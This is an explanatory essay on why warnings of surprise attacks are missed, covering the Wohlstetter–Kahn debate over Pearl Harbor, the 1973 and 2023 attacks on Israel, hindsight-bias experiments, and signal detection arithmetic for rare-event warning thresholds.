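# Why warning signs of surprise attacks are missed, and whether better warning or risk management protects more

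## What are a surprise attack, a warning and a warning failure?

A surprise attack is one the victim is unprepared for because it did not expect the attack itself or its time, place or method. Surprise can make up for having a smaller force. In the air raid that opened the Six-Day War of June 1967, around 200 Israeli aircraft destroyed more than 400 Egyptian ones, according to *Strategic Surprise* (2025), an exchange between two scholars published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. The Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* lists two recent victims, Israel in October 2023 and Iran in June 2025, when Israeli strikes caught Tehran unready.

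Attackers who try to achieve surprise nearly always seem to succeed. In *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, the Israeli historian Gat (2024) concluded that surprise succeeded in every twentieth-century case in which a state attempted it. He later counted about a dozen such attempts at the start of a war. These findings may overstate how often surprise succeeds, because an attack that is called off when the target is found on alert leaves little evidence for historians.

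*Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996), an Israeli colonel's study of the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, reports that in most surprise attacks the victim had plenty of information pointing to the attack. Researchers at first blamed a shortage of information, but later studies of the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950 and the 1973 war found that the victims had misread reliable intelligence.

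### The vocabulary of warning

Strategic warning is notice, days to months ahead, that an adversary may attack. For example, Radio Prague's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968* recounts from declassified papers that on 2 August 1968 the CIA warned of a build-up of Soviet-led forces and said an invasion of Czechoslovakia could come two weeks later. Tactical warning is notice, minutes to hours ahead, that an attack is starting or about to start. The standard Cold War example is detecting missiles or bombers already in flight.

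Most writers distinguish strategic from tactical warning by time, but some don't. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) found surprisingly little agreement among American intelligence officers on what warning is. Jack Davis of the CIA, for example, used "strategic" for broad dangers and "tactical" for specific incidents. Proctor would drop both terms.

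An indicator is an observable event, chosen in advance, that is more likely if an adversary is preparing an attack than if it is not. An army that plans to cross the Suez Canal needs bridges, so the movement of bridging equipment to the bank would be an indicator. Analysts list such events and compare them with a baseline of normal activity. Proctor gives six tests on which writers largely agree: a good indicator is timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Unique indicators are hard to find because armies also move equipment such as bridges during exercises.

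A signal is information that points to the coming attack. On 20 August 1968 the CIA noted that Soviet leaders had cut short their holidays for an emergency meeting, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia began that night. Noise is information that is irrelevant or points the wrong way, and is hard to tell from signals at the time. The calendar was noise for Israeli analysts in 1973, when the Egyptian and Syrian planners chose a date in Ramadan partly in the hope that Israel would think no Muslim country would start a war in the holy month. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor established both terms in the field.

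The two kinds of error are false alarms, where a warning is given but no attack follows, and misses, where an attack comes without a warning. False alarms are hard to identify because a correct warning may lead the intended victim to mobilise, which may deter the attacker. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) cites the observation that most successful warnings look like false alarms afterwards.

### Five steps, and how each one fails

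A CIA study that Proctor summarises describes warning as a fragile chain. Agencies collect signs of a threat, analysts interpret them, someone communicates the conclusion, leaders decide what to do, and forces or officials carry out the response. A warning failure is a break anywhere along the chain.

When collection fails, intelligence agencies never get the information they need. Shortly before October 1973, Egypt apparently gave up waiting for long-range bombers and decided to neutralise Israel's air force with a dense system of anti-aircraft missiles. Israeli intelligence knew that Egypt had the missiles but did not know that its doctrine had changed. Some facts cannot be collected at all, and a 1992 task force of the Director of Central Intelligence pointed out that agencies cannot easily anticipate decisions that foreign leaders have not yet made.

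Analysis fails when analysts have the information but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Before the Tet Offensive, the Communist attack in South Vietnam at the lunar new year in 1968, US analysts detected the build-up but did not expect a major offensive during the holiday (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*). Such errors often stem from a conception, a settled belief about what an adversary wants and can do that shapes how people interpret new reports.

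Warning can also fail when a correct conclusion reaches the people who need it too late or not at all. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept American foreign intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information in time. Reginald Jones, who worked in British technical intelligence during the Second World War, said that intelligence must "bark at the right time". Warning too early risks a false alarm, and warning too late leaves no time to act.

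The fourth step belongs to leaders. The CIA told President Lyndon Johnson that the Kremlin's emergency meeting of August 1968 was probably connected with an invasion, but he rejected that reading. The United States was not itself the target. Stalin had far more at stake in 1941. According to the publisher's summary of *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982), he had abundant warning of German plans but believed he could avert the attack by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, reputedly expressed the leader's view as "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." People still disagree about whether convincing leaders is part of an intelligence officer's job. Western services are supposed to stay out of policy, and an officer who presses a leader to act on a warning is already partly involved in it.

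The response comes last, and it can be too small or too late even when everyone believes the warning. In 1973 Israel had a small standing army and a large reserve, and it planned on having more than 48 hours' notice to call up the reserve. On 5 October the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, put the regular army and air force on their highest alert but did not mobilise the reserves. By the next morning it was obvious that Egypt and Syria were going to attack, and only hours remained. The government also decided against a pre-emptive air strike, mainly because it feared losing American support.

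An attack can surprise a state even though analysts have warned of it correctly. US intelligence described the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 in great detail beforehand, and the Biden administration accepted the warning, but the French and German governments did not. Ikani traces their doubt to memories of the false intelligence on Iraqi weapons two decades earlier and to the US government's own surprise at the fall of Kabul in 2021. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded and had to leave overland. According to INSS, Ukraine's leaders also disregarded the warning, although the Americans and the British had given them the planned date. "Intelligence failure" describes such cases poorly, so Ikani grades analysis, communication and political reception separately instead of judging them as a whole.

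### Degrees and kinds of surprise

*Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025), a study by a retired Israeli intelligence colonel, sets out three dimensions of surprise identified by the Israeli scholar Efraim Kam. First, the event contradicts what the victim expected. Second, the victim has not prepared for it, especially for its time and place. Third, the victim cannot respond effectively once it comes. Chorev, also drawing on Kam, describes the second dimension as a failure of advance warning and explains that the more mistaken the victim's assumptions are, the later and vaguer any warning will be, and the less ready its forces will be when the attack comes.

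Intelligence reports can lead an army to strengthen its defences even when the analysts who wrote them do not expect an attack, as happened on the Golan Heights in 1973. Israeli military intelligence wrongly judged that Syria was not heading for war. But it had also reported the Syrian build-up in the weeks before the war, and those reports led the army to raise its force on the Heights from 77 tanks to 177. Gat, in his reply to his critic in the INSS exchange, argues that the Golan would have fallen without those extra tanks, a late warning from an Egyptian agent and the mobilisation of reserves on the morning of the war, though this cannot be verified.

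In 1983, writing about the same war, Zvi Lanir drew a different distinction, between situational and fundamental surprises. A situational surprise is an unexpected act that still fits the victim's picture of the world. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, would count because American estimators expected a Soviet bomb, but at least five years later. A fundamental surprise shows that the victim's picture of the world, including its picture of itself, was false. Israel suffered one in 1973, when it misjudged the date of the attack and also discovered, in Lanir's words, that its "self-image, including perceptions of its military and societal strength, was flawed".

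More sensors and faster reporting can help against a situational surprise. They may do little against a fundamental one, because the analysts who choose the indicators share the false assumptions and tend to leave out events that those assumptions rule out. Shapira applies this distinction to 7 October 2023, when Israel's ideas about deterring Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, no longer matched the facts. He wants early warning to cover signs that a state's own assumptions are out of date, and he wants commanders to share responsibility for it with intelligence officers. However, a state usually learns which kind of surprise it faced only after the attack.

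### Judging capabilities and judging intentions

Most intelligence analysts define a threat as a capability combined with a hostile intention. Capabilities are what an adversary's forces could do, which analysts can estimate partly by counting tanks, aircraft and missiles. Intentions are what its leaders mean to do, which may be known to only a handful of people and can change at the last minute. Cynthia Grabo, author of the standard American handbook on warning, thought warning had failed more often for lack of political perception than for lack of military evidence. Korea in 1950 fits her view. According to War on the Rocks, a defence publication, the United States picked up many signals of Chinese intervention, but General Douglas MacArthur and his staff considered such a move possible but irrational, and refused to act.

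The scholar Michael Handel concluded that it is always safer to plan for what the enemy can do. But a state that prepares for every capability of every neighbour has to keep its forces near their maximum all the time, and Gat says that no country can keep that up, least of all one that depends on reservists.

Capabilities are also harder to judge than a count of weapons suggests. On 17 September 1973 Israel's director of military intelligence told the General Staff that the Arab states could not go to war for the moment, because of Israeli air superiority. If going to war meant defeating Israel, the judgement was defensible. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted a limited war that would bring a political gain, and his army was strong enough for that. An estimate of what an enemy can do therefore depends on a guess about what it is trying to do. In 1973 the error reinforced itself, because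 analysts who thought Egypt incapable of a successful crossing of the Suez Canal had little reason to take Sadat's threats seriously.

### Five cases

Together, five attacks show failures at every step after intelligence collection. The latest is the Hamas assault of 7 October 2023, in which attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages, according to Military Strategy Magazine.

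| Attack | What people knew beforehand | What they did not do | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | US officials had signs of a Japanese attack and sent last-minute warning messages | Get a warning to Hawaii while forces there could still act on it | Ikani |
| October 1973 war | Israeli intelligence watched Syrian forces mass for weeks | Mobilise the reserves before the morning of the attack | Chorev; INSS |
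| 11 September 2001 | US agencies held various signals of attacks by al-Qaida | Share them in time, or win over leaders preoccupied with missile defence | Langan Riekhof and Lin; Ikani |
| Ukraine, February 2022 | US and British intelligence warned of the invasion and its date | Accept the warning, in Kyiv, Paris and Berlin | Ikani; INSS |
| 7 October 2023 | Israeli officers considered an attack in the early hours and rated it unlikely | Raise the alert at dawn and send more forces | INSS |

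### Two remedies

Warning reform means changes to intelligence collection, analysis, organisation or communication that aim to make warnings earlier, more accurate or more likely to be heeded. For example, the Agranat Commission, which investigated the 1973 failure, proposed giving Israel's prime minister an intelligence adviser independent of the army. Risk management means arranging forces, systems and plans so that an attack or accident does limited harm even without warning. A simple example is keeping a garrison above a fixed minimum size regardless of current intelligence. In Kam's terms, reform addresses the victim's expectations and its advance notice of the time and place of attack, while risk management addresses its ability to respond.

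In the INSS exchange, Avner Barnea argues for better warning and Gat for risk management. Barnea wants Israel to study how the United States and Britain have reformed their intelligence services and to adapt what fits. Gat wants a minimum level of military preparedness that would prevent a total catastrophe if a surprise attack came anyway. This disagreement predates both of the wars that prompted the exchange. In Israel's early years, the chief of staff, Yigael Yadin, opposed deep cuts to the army. The prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, answered that the country needed the money for development and could manage with a small standing force, because intelligence would give it time to call up the reserves.

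## Why did the signs before Pearl Harbor look like noise?

Whether better warning is worth pursuing depends partly on why warnings fail, and the best-known explanation comes from a study of a single attack. On 7 December 1941 aircraft from six Japanese carriers bombed the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. By then American codebreakers had been reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages for over a year. In 1945 and 1946 a joint committee of Congress investigated how the attack could have succeeded when the government had such good intelligence, was almost certain that war was coming and had plans that foresaw this type of attack. Some Americans accused commanders in Hawaii of negligence. Others thought President Franklin Roosevelt had let the attack happen to bring the country into the war.

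In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the American research organisation RAND, looked for the answer in the intelligence itself. The Pentagon classified her manuscript, so for a time she could not read her own work, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019).

### What officials had in front of them

Wohlstetter reconstructed the intelligence picture as it had looked to the people involved before the attack. She found that Washington was well informed and could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. But the signs of the attack were scattered across several agencies, and nobody at the centre combined them. Some got lost among signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy kept others from people who could have used them.

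The way decoded messages were handled helps explain why the signs looked like noise. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, describes it in a 1991 article republished by HistoryNet. Army and navy codebreakers solved and translated 50 to 75 messages a day. Intelligence officers carried the most important ones in locked briefcases to a handful of senior officials, then took the papers back and burned them. The officials therefore had no old messages on hand to compare with the new ones. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet in Hawaii, did not receive this material, which was code-named MAGIC. *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), a history published by the US National Security Agency, attributes this to a policy of protecting the source and keeping diplomatic analysis in Washington.

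### Five signs and how people read them

Kahn rejected Wohlstetter's theory, so it is striking how many of the best examples for it come from him.

Japanese diplomats in Honolulu regularly sent Tokyo reports on the warships in Pearl Harbor. In one intercepted message, Tokyo told them to divide the anchorage into smaller areas so they could report each ship's position more precisely. In hindsight this looks like preparation for an air raid, but officials at the time took it as a sign of thorough Japanese intelligence or of a wish to shorten the messages. Tokyo was also getting reports on ships in the Philippines, at the Panama Canal and in San Francisco, San Diego and Seattle. Kahn counts 59 such intercepts about the Philippines between 1 August and 6 December 1941 and only 20 about Hawaii, so an analyst judging by volume would have expected an attack on Manila.

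The US Navy also lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers. It could read very few of the Japanese navy's messages, so its listening units in Hawaii and the Philippines relied on traffic analysis, working out where ships were and what they were doing from call signs, addresses and the volume of messages. On 1 December the Japanese changed the call signs of all their ships, only a month after the previous change, although a set usually lasted six months. The unit in Hawaii took this as another step towards large operations, and on 2 December it reported an "almost complete blank" on the carriers.

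The analysts had a sensible explanation for the Japanese carriers' radio silence. Carrier communications had also vanished in February and July 1941, and both times the analysts had guessed correctly that the ships were staying near Japan. They now supposed that the carriers were in home waters again, covering a move to the south. The listening unit on Corregidor, in the Philippines, had reported that the main carriers were in home ports as of 26 November, and had called its evaluation reliable. The strike force sailed for Hawaii that day. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) use a probability model and conclude that the radio silence carried considerable information, which people misread at the time.

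In early December, American codebreakers learned that Tokyo had ordered its missions in London, Hong Kong, Singapore and Manila to destroy their code machines, and had told its Washington embassy to burn most of its codes. Governments do this when they expect to lose an embassy, so the orders were strong evidence that war, or at least a break in relations, was close, but American leaders already believed that. The orders did not indicate a target, and three of the four cities were in the region where Washington expected Japan to strike.

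The "winds" message had the same weakness. On 19 November Tokyo told its diplomats that if communications were about to be cut off, it would warn them through a false weather forecast in a news broadcast. "East wind rain" would mean that relations with the United States were in danger. The Americans decrypted this message on 28 November and listened frantically for the forecast. Laurance Safford, who headed the navy's codebreaking section, later insisted that a station had heard it on 4 December and that someone had removed the record, but almost nobody supported him. Kahn points out that the forecast could only have confirmed that relations were strained, which every newspaper reader already knew.

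The fifth sign was the largest, and the Americans read it correctly. Throughout November, listening units in Hawaii and on Corregidor reported Japanese ships and aircraft massing around Formosa (now Taiwan) and other points to the south. On 27 November the chief of naval operations sent his Pacific commanders a "war warning" that listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible objectives. Japan did attack that region in the same opening campaign as Pearl Harbor. The evidence that drew attention away from Hawaii was therefore mostly accurate, and it explained the code burning, the call signs and the missing carriers well enough that no other explanation seemed necessary.

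### Why more information might not have helped

In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, an April 1965 RAND paper excerpted on the business blog SKMurphy, Wohlstetter defines a signal as any evidence that points to an adversary's action or intention. She counts all other evidence as noise.

On this definition, whether a message is a signal depends on which event is coming, so nobody can tell by examining the message alone. The build-up around Formosa was a signal of the attack on the Philippines but noise for anyone trying to foresee the attack on Hawaii. The order to divide up the harbour pointed to an air raid if Japan was planning one and to diligent intelligence work if it was not, and only the attack showed which was true. Wohlstetter wrote in her book that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

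That is why Wohlstetter doubted that more data would solve the problem. More listening stations would have picked up more reports from Honolulu, but also more from Manila, Panama and San Diego. To sort them, an analyst needs some idea of what the enemy might do, and the messages do not supply it. That idea comes largely from judging how much risk the enemy will accept, which depends on what the enemy thinks the risks are, and therefore on what it thinks of its opponent. She concluded that the Americans had underestimated the risks Japan was willing to run. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds that American planners had trouble believing Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

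Analysts were also cautious because earlier signs of an attack had come to nothing, and each false alarm lowered the country's guard a little. Another reason for their caution was that almost any military move can be reversed. A fleet that has sailed can still turn back, so an analyst who says an attack is certain may be wrong even if every fact in the report is right.

### Schelling and the poverty of expectations

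In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling differed slightly from her, blaming strategic analysis more than warning. He thought that few governments had ever been more expectant than the United States in December 1941, but that it expected the wrong thing. He saw the danger for the future in "a poverty of expectations", a routine preoccupation with a few dangers that are familiar but not necessarily likely.

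According to Schelling, a possibility that planners have never seriously considered looks strange to them. They think it improbable because it looks strange, and they see no need to consider it because they think it improbable. He countered this reasoning with conditional probability. An attack on Pearl Harbor was a long shot for Japan, but so was any war with the United States. Once you assume that Japan had decided on war, an attack on the fleet that could interfere with its plans no longer looks reckless. The US government was counting on the fleet's presence in Hawaii to deter Japan, but Schelling pointed out that a good deterrent can also be an excellent target.

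Congress found that American plans had contemplated an attack on Pearl Harbor, but planners gave the possibility too little weight. Schelling's advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because a planner who took every conceivable target seriously in November 1941 would also have had to worry about Panama and San Diego. Schelling called it a genuine dilemma that the planners who matter are also busy with allies, budgets and public debate, which all push them towards a few vivid dangers.

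### Kahn's objection

Kahn rejected Wohlstetter's claim that the Americans had the relevant material but that irrelevant material drowned it out. "There were no true signals," he replied. The attack succeeded because Japan kept its plan secret. It never told its ambassadors about the plan, and it never radioed its strike force a message that mentioned Pearl Harbor, so no codebreaker could have found one.

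His case rests on which codes the Americans could read. They solved most messages in PURPLE, the machine cipher of the Japanese embassies, within hours. Messages in the codes that consulates such as Honolulu used took about a week on average to go from interception to distribution, and the codebreakers never solved 10 to 15 per cent of them. By December 1941 the Americans could understand only 10 to 15 per cent of each message in the Japanese navy's main operational code, which they called JN-25. Japan's admirals had told nothing about the attack to the diplomats whose messages the Americans could read.

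Parker's history strengthens this objection. Between early September and 4 December, American stations intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages in JN-25 and several lesser systems, but nobody was reading messages in any of these systems as they came in. The navy was short of codebreakers, and most of those it had worked on diplomatic traffic. When its staff decrypted some of the naval messages in 1945 and 1946, they found orders for carrier aircraft to practise firing torpedoes at anchored warships. Other messages concerned refuelling at sea and carriers loading drums of extra oil. Parker argues that these messages would have revealed a naval target far out in the Pacific, and that with them the United States might have avoided the disaster.

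Even some of the diplomatic messages came too late. On 2 December Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu whether the warships had torpedo nets. That message reached Washington on 23 December. The consulate replied on 6 December that it believed the battleships had none, and the US Army translated the reply on 8 December.

So Wohlstetter's claim that the Americans did not lack relevant material is too strong, because they lacked the most relevant material. In the five-step chain of warning, Pearl Harbor was partly a failure of collection, which can sometimes be fixed. The navy later read enough of JN-25 to foresee the Japanese attack on Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor.

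Much of Wohlstetter's account still holds. She and Kahn disagree partly about what "signal" means. He uses it for a clear indication of the attack, and she uses it for any evidence that points towards the attack, however ambiguous. There were several signals in her sense but none in his. Kahn's own explanation of the harbour message and the silent carriers shows reasonable people fitting ambiguous facts into what they already expected, which is the process Wohlstetter described.

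Even if analysts had been able to read the naval messages, they would still have had to separate the important ones from the noise. Parker prints 72 messages, chosen by people who knew which fleet mattered and where it went. An analyst in November 1941 would have had to find those 72 among more than 26,000. The torpedo practice on its own would also have fitted a raid on Manila or Singapore, and only the fuel arrangements suggested a much longer voyage. Kahn dismissed Parker's argument as hindsight. That seems too harsh, because an analyst who could read the messages would at least have had reason to ask where a refuelled carrier force was going.

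The Philippines are a rough comparison, since American forces there had a PURPLE machine and good reason to expect an attack. Kahn says they were surprised anyway. Parker reports that the small Asiatic Fleet lost only two patrol aircraft and a gunboat on the first day, and he gives radio intelligence a major share of the credit, but the evidence for that is weak. The fleet's surface ships were in southern ports partly because Washington had rejected their admiral's plan to keep them at Manila.

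### Hindsight bias

Wohlstetter noticed that in most histories of Pearl Harbor the confusion had faded and the true signals stood out clearly. Psychologists now call this hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments that tested for it. Fischhoff says in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced the research.

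Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. The four passages covered the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and, in two cases, patients in therapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event had ended. Four other groups read an extra sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one, and for three of these groups the sentence was false. Groups usually had about 20 students. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

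Students who did not know the result of the Gurkha war gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. In the later experiments, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to ignore it.

| What the students estimated | Outcomes rated more likely by students who had been told they happened | Average rise |
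|---|---|---|
| How likely the outcome had been | 24 of 24 | 10.8 percentage points |
| What they would have answered had they not known the outcome | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| What other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

Asking people to set aside what they knew made almost no difference. This matters for inquiries into surprise attacks, whose members also try to set aside what they know.

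Fischhoff also asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Students who did not know the outcome gave a rating of 4.28 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, and those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78. Learning the outcome changed which facts seemed important. This is the closest experimental parallel to Wohlstetter's claim, because a historian who picks out the signals of December 1941 makes the same kind of judgement.

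The effect was moderate. On average, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, so a one-in-five chance would come to look like one in three. Only about 2 per cent of the students who were told the outcome called it certain. But the news raised the odds more for outcomes that had seemed less likely, and surprise attacks are by definition ones their victims thought unlikely.

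FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. In the successful study, from 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually count as medium-sized. One of the failed replications, from 2025, suggested that the original is hard to reproduce. Fischhoff's exact figures came from small groups and should not carry much weight.

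Hindsight bias does not excuse every missed warning, because some signs that look obvious afterwards were obvious beforehand. But the experiments give a reason to distrust the impression of obviousness and to look for evidence that does not depend on it. Good evidence includes a dated memorandum in which an analyst drew the right conclusion before the attack, or a count of how often the same sign had appeared with no attack to follow, as when the Japanese carriers twice went silent earlier.

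Wohlstetter concluded that "no magic, in code or otherwise, will provide certainty" and that "our plans must work without it", rather than calling for better analysts. (Magic was the cover name of the decrypts.) Her conclusion also holds if Kahn was right that even a spy in Tokyo or regular flights over Japan might not have uncovered the plan, because a country whose enemy can keep a secret that well has the same reason to prepare for an attack without warning. In 1965 she added that governments should prepare a finer range of responses, so that leaders can do something useful while the evidence is still ambiguous.

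## How well can rare attacks be detected?

Much of the evidence that appears before an attack also appears when no attack is coming, as the Japanese carriers' radio silence did in February and July 1941. Any warning service will therefore make mistakes. Signal detection theory is a method for working out how many mistakes of each kind to expect. It grew out of military efforts to spot aircraft by radar, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it. The US National Academies list it among the methods that American intelligence agencies have neglected.

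### Two overlapping curves

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the idea with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In the paper's example, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 and diseased eyes have pressures between 10 and 50. Only a diseased eye can produce a reading of 45, but either kind can produce a reading of 25. The doctor can still be consistent by choosing a cut-off, say 30, and treating every eye that reaches it.

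Suppose an intelligence staff sums up everything it knows about a hostile neighbour in one score each week. Over many ordinary weeks the scores form a bell curve, with most near the average and a few very high or very low. The scores from weeks just before an attack form a second bell curve further to the right. Detectability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the staff is guessing. The threshold is the score at which the staff issues a warning.

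A week can end in a miss, a false alarm, a hit (a warning before an attack) or a correct rejection (no warning and no attack).

Lowering the threshold produces both more hits and more false alarms. In another of Swets and colleagues' illustrations, a radiologist orders further tests when the chance of breast cancer is above 5 per cent. She finds 80 of every 100 cancers but also flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. If she lowers the cut-off to 2 per cent, she finds 95 of the cancers but flags 50 of the healthy women, because she is no better at reading X-rays than before. Only a higher d′, which means better evidence or better use of it, can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time.

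### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

Suppose the staff decides once a week whether to warn, an attack comes in one week of every 1,000 (about once in 19 years), and d′ is 2. To catch 90 per cent of attacks, the staff must set its threshold 0.72 standard deviations above the average for ordinary weeks. About 23.6 per cent of ordinary weeks also score that high, so the country would be on alert almost one week in four. In 1,000 weeks the staff will issue about 236 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct warnings, so about 0.4 per cent of its warnings will be correct.

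In the example, ordinary weeks outnumber attack weeks by 999 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are attacks. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, shows the same effect in a company where 2 per cent of employees use drugs. The company's drug test catches 95 per cent of users and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of everyone else, which makes it much more accurate than radiologists reading mammograms. Among 1,000 employees, 68 test positive, but only 19 of them are users. If users were as rare as attack weeks, fewer than 2 per cent of the positive results would be right.

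If the staff wanted half of its warnings to be true, it would need a threshold about 4.2 standard deviations above the ordinary average, and it would then catch about 1.5 per cent of attacks. A government that plans to act only on unambiguous warning will therefore usually get none before an attack. American warning specialists have traditionally divided warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous", and Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war that this division gives policymakers a false sense of security.

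The table shows the effect of better evidence by changing only d′ and keeping the hit rate at 90 per cent. The comparisons come from a list of published values in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

| d′ | Comparable test | False alarms per 1,000 weeks | Share of warnings that are true |
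|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tornado forecasts | 610 | 0.15% |
| 2 | PSA blood test for prostate cancer | 236 | 0.4% |
| 3 | Rarely reported for any test | 43 | 2% |
| 4 | Higher than anything on the list | 3 | 22% |

Most common diagnostic tests have a d′ between 1 and 2, and eyewitnesses identifying faces score about 0.8. The example's value of 2 may therefore be too high for the intelligence staff, since attackers, unlike tumours, try to hide. To catch 90 per cent of attacks and have half of its warnings come true, the staff would need a d′ of about 4.4.

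### Where to set the threshold

A warning can be worth giving even if it is probably false, because missing an attack may do far more harm than a false alarm. The best threshold for giving a warning depends on the size of that difference.

The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if an attack is coming than if it isn't. For a score, this is the height of the attack curve at that score divided by the height of the ordinary curve. When both curves have the same spread, a score x standard deviations above the ordinary average has a likelihood ratio of e^(d′x − d′²/2). If d′ is 2, the ratio is 1 at x = 1, halfway between the peaks. The threshold that catches 90 per cent of attacks is below that point, so the staff would sometimes warn on scores that are more likely in an ordinary week than in an attack week.

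Staying silent costs the chance of an attack, given the evidence, multiplied by the cost of a miss. Warning costs the chance of no attack multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. The staff should warn when silence has the higher expected cost, and rearranging that comparison gives the rule:

**likelihood ratio > [P(no attack) / P(attack)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]**

A warning needs stronger evidence when attacks are rarer, but weaker evidence is enough when a miss would be worse. In the example, P(no attack)/P(attack) is 999. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, multiplying 999 by 1/1,000 gives almost 1, so the staff should warn whenever the score is more likely in an attack week than in an ordinary one.

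| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Attacks caught | False alarms per 1,000 weeks | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 17% |
| 100 | 44% | 16 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 159 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 560 | 0.2% |

Following the rule sometimes means accepting missed attacks. At a ratio of 100, a staff that did everything right would still miss more than half of attacks, and an inquiry that looked only at the misses would probably call each one a failure.

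In this rule, the harm from a miss includes only what a warning would have prevented. That harm is small if the army could not have responded in time anyway, or if the country's defences would hold without notice. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what people do in response. Swets and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can set several thresholds, each for a different action, which fits Wohlstetter's call in 1965 for a finer range of responses. Cancelling leave causes little disruption and needs only weak evidence, while calling up the reserves needs much stronger evidence. In the bottom row of the table, the staff would take its precaution in more than half of all weeks, so the government might as well make it permanent.

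In practice, thresholds may move for less careful reasons, such as a recent miss. In May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the crew of the American frigate *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet in the Persian Gulf, judged it not hostile and sent it a routine warning. The jet fired two missiles, which killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. McClelland thinks the *Stark* attack probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk a false alarm. He sees the same pattern in the false claims about Iraqi weapons that came soon after American agencies missed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experiments show that people move their thresholds when the consequences of misses and false alarms change, but the link between these events is his conjecture.

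### Combining several signs

An analyst usually gets a series of reports rather than a single score, and has to decide how much each one should change the estimate. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's research on this problem, described one method in 1972 in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. The theorem can be written as R = P × L, where P is the odds of an attack before the latest report, L is the report's likelihood ratio, and R is the odds afterwards, which become P when the next report comes in. Zlotnick's example is a report that foreign troops have moved to a border. If the analyst thinks such a move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, L is 2 and the odds double.

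Zlotnick thought this had a psychological advantage because the analyst never has to defend an opinion about whether war is coming. She only judges how well each report fits with war and with peace, and a formula combines those judgments into a probability of war.

In the running example, the odds of an attack start at 1 to 999. Suppose five signs appear in the same week, each twice as likely before an attack as at other times. If they are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, and the chance of an attack rises from 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Ten such signs would raise it to about 50 per cent. If each of the five signs is instead five times as likely before an attack, they multiply the odds by 3,125, and the chance rises to about 76 per cent.

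Several warning signs are much stronger evidence than one only if they occur largely independently in ordinary weeks. Suppose the signs are troops moving to the border, bridging equipment coming forward, cancelled leave, a call-up of reservists and new field hospitals. Each always appears before an attack, and also in one ordinary week in five. If they occurred independently, all five would coincide in only one ordinary week in 3,125. But a large exercise would produce them all together. If the neighbour holds such an exercise in one ordinary week in five, and the signs never appear otherwise, then seeing all five is no more informative than seeing one. The likelihood ratio is still 5, and the chance of an attack is about 0.5 per cent. An analyst who multiplied the five ratios would overestimate that chance by a factor of about 150. In a real case the signs would not always appear together,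 so each one after the first would add a little evidence.

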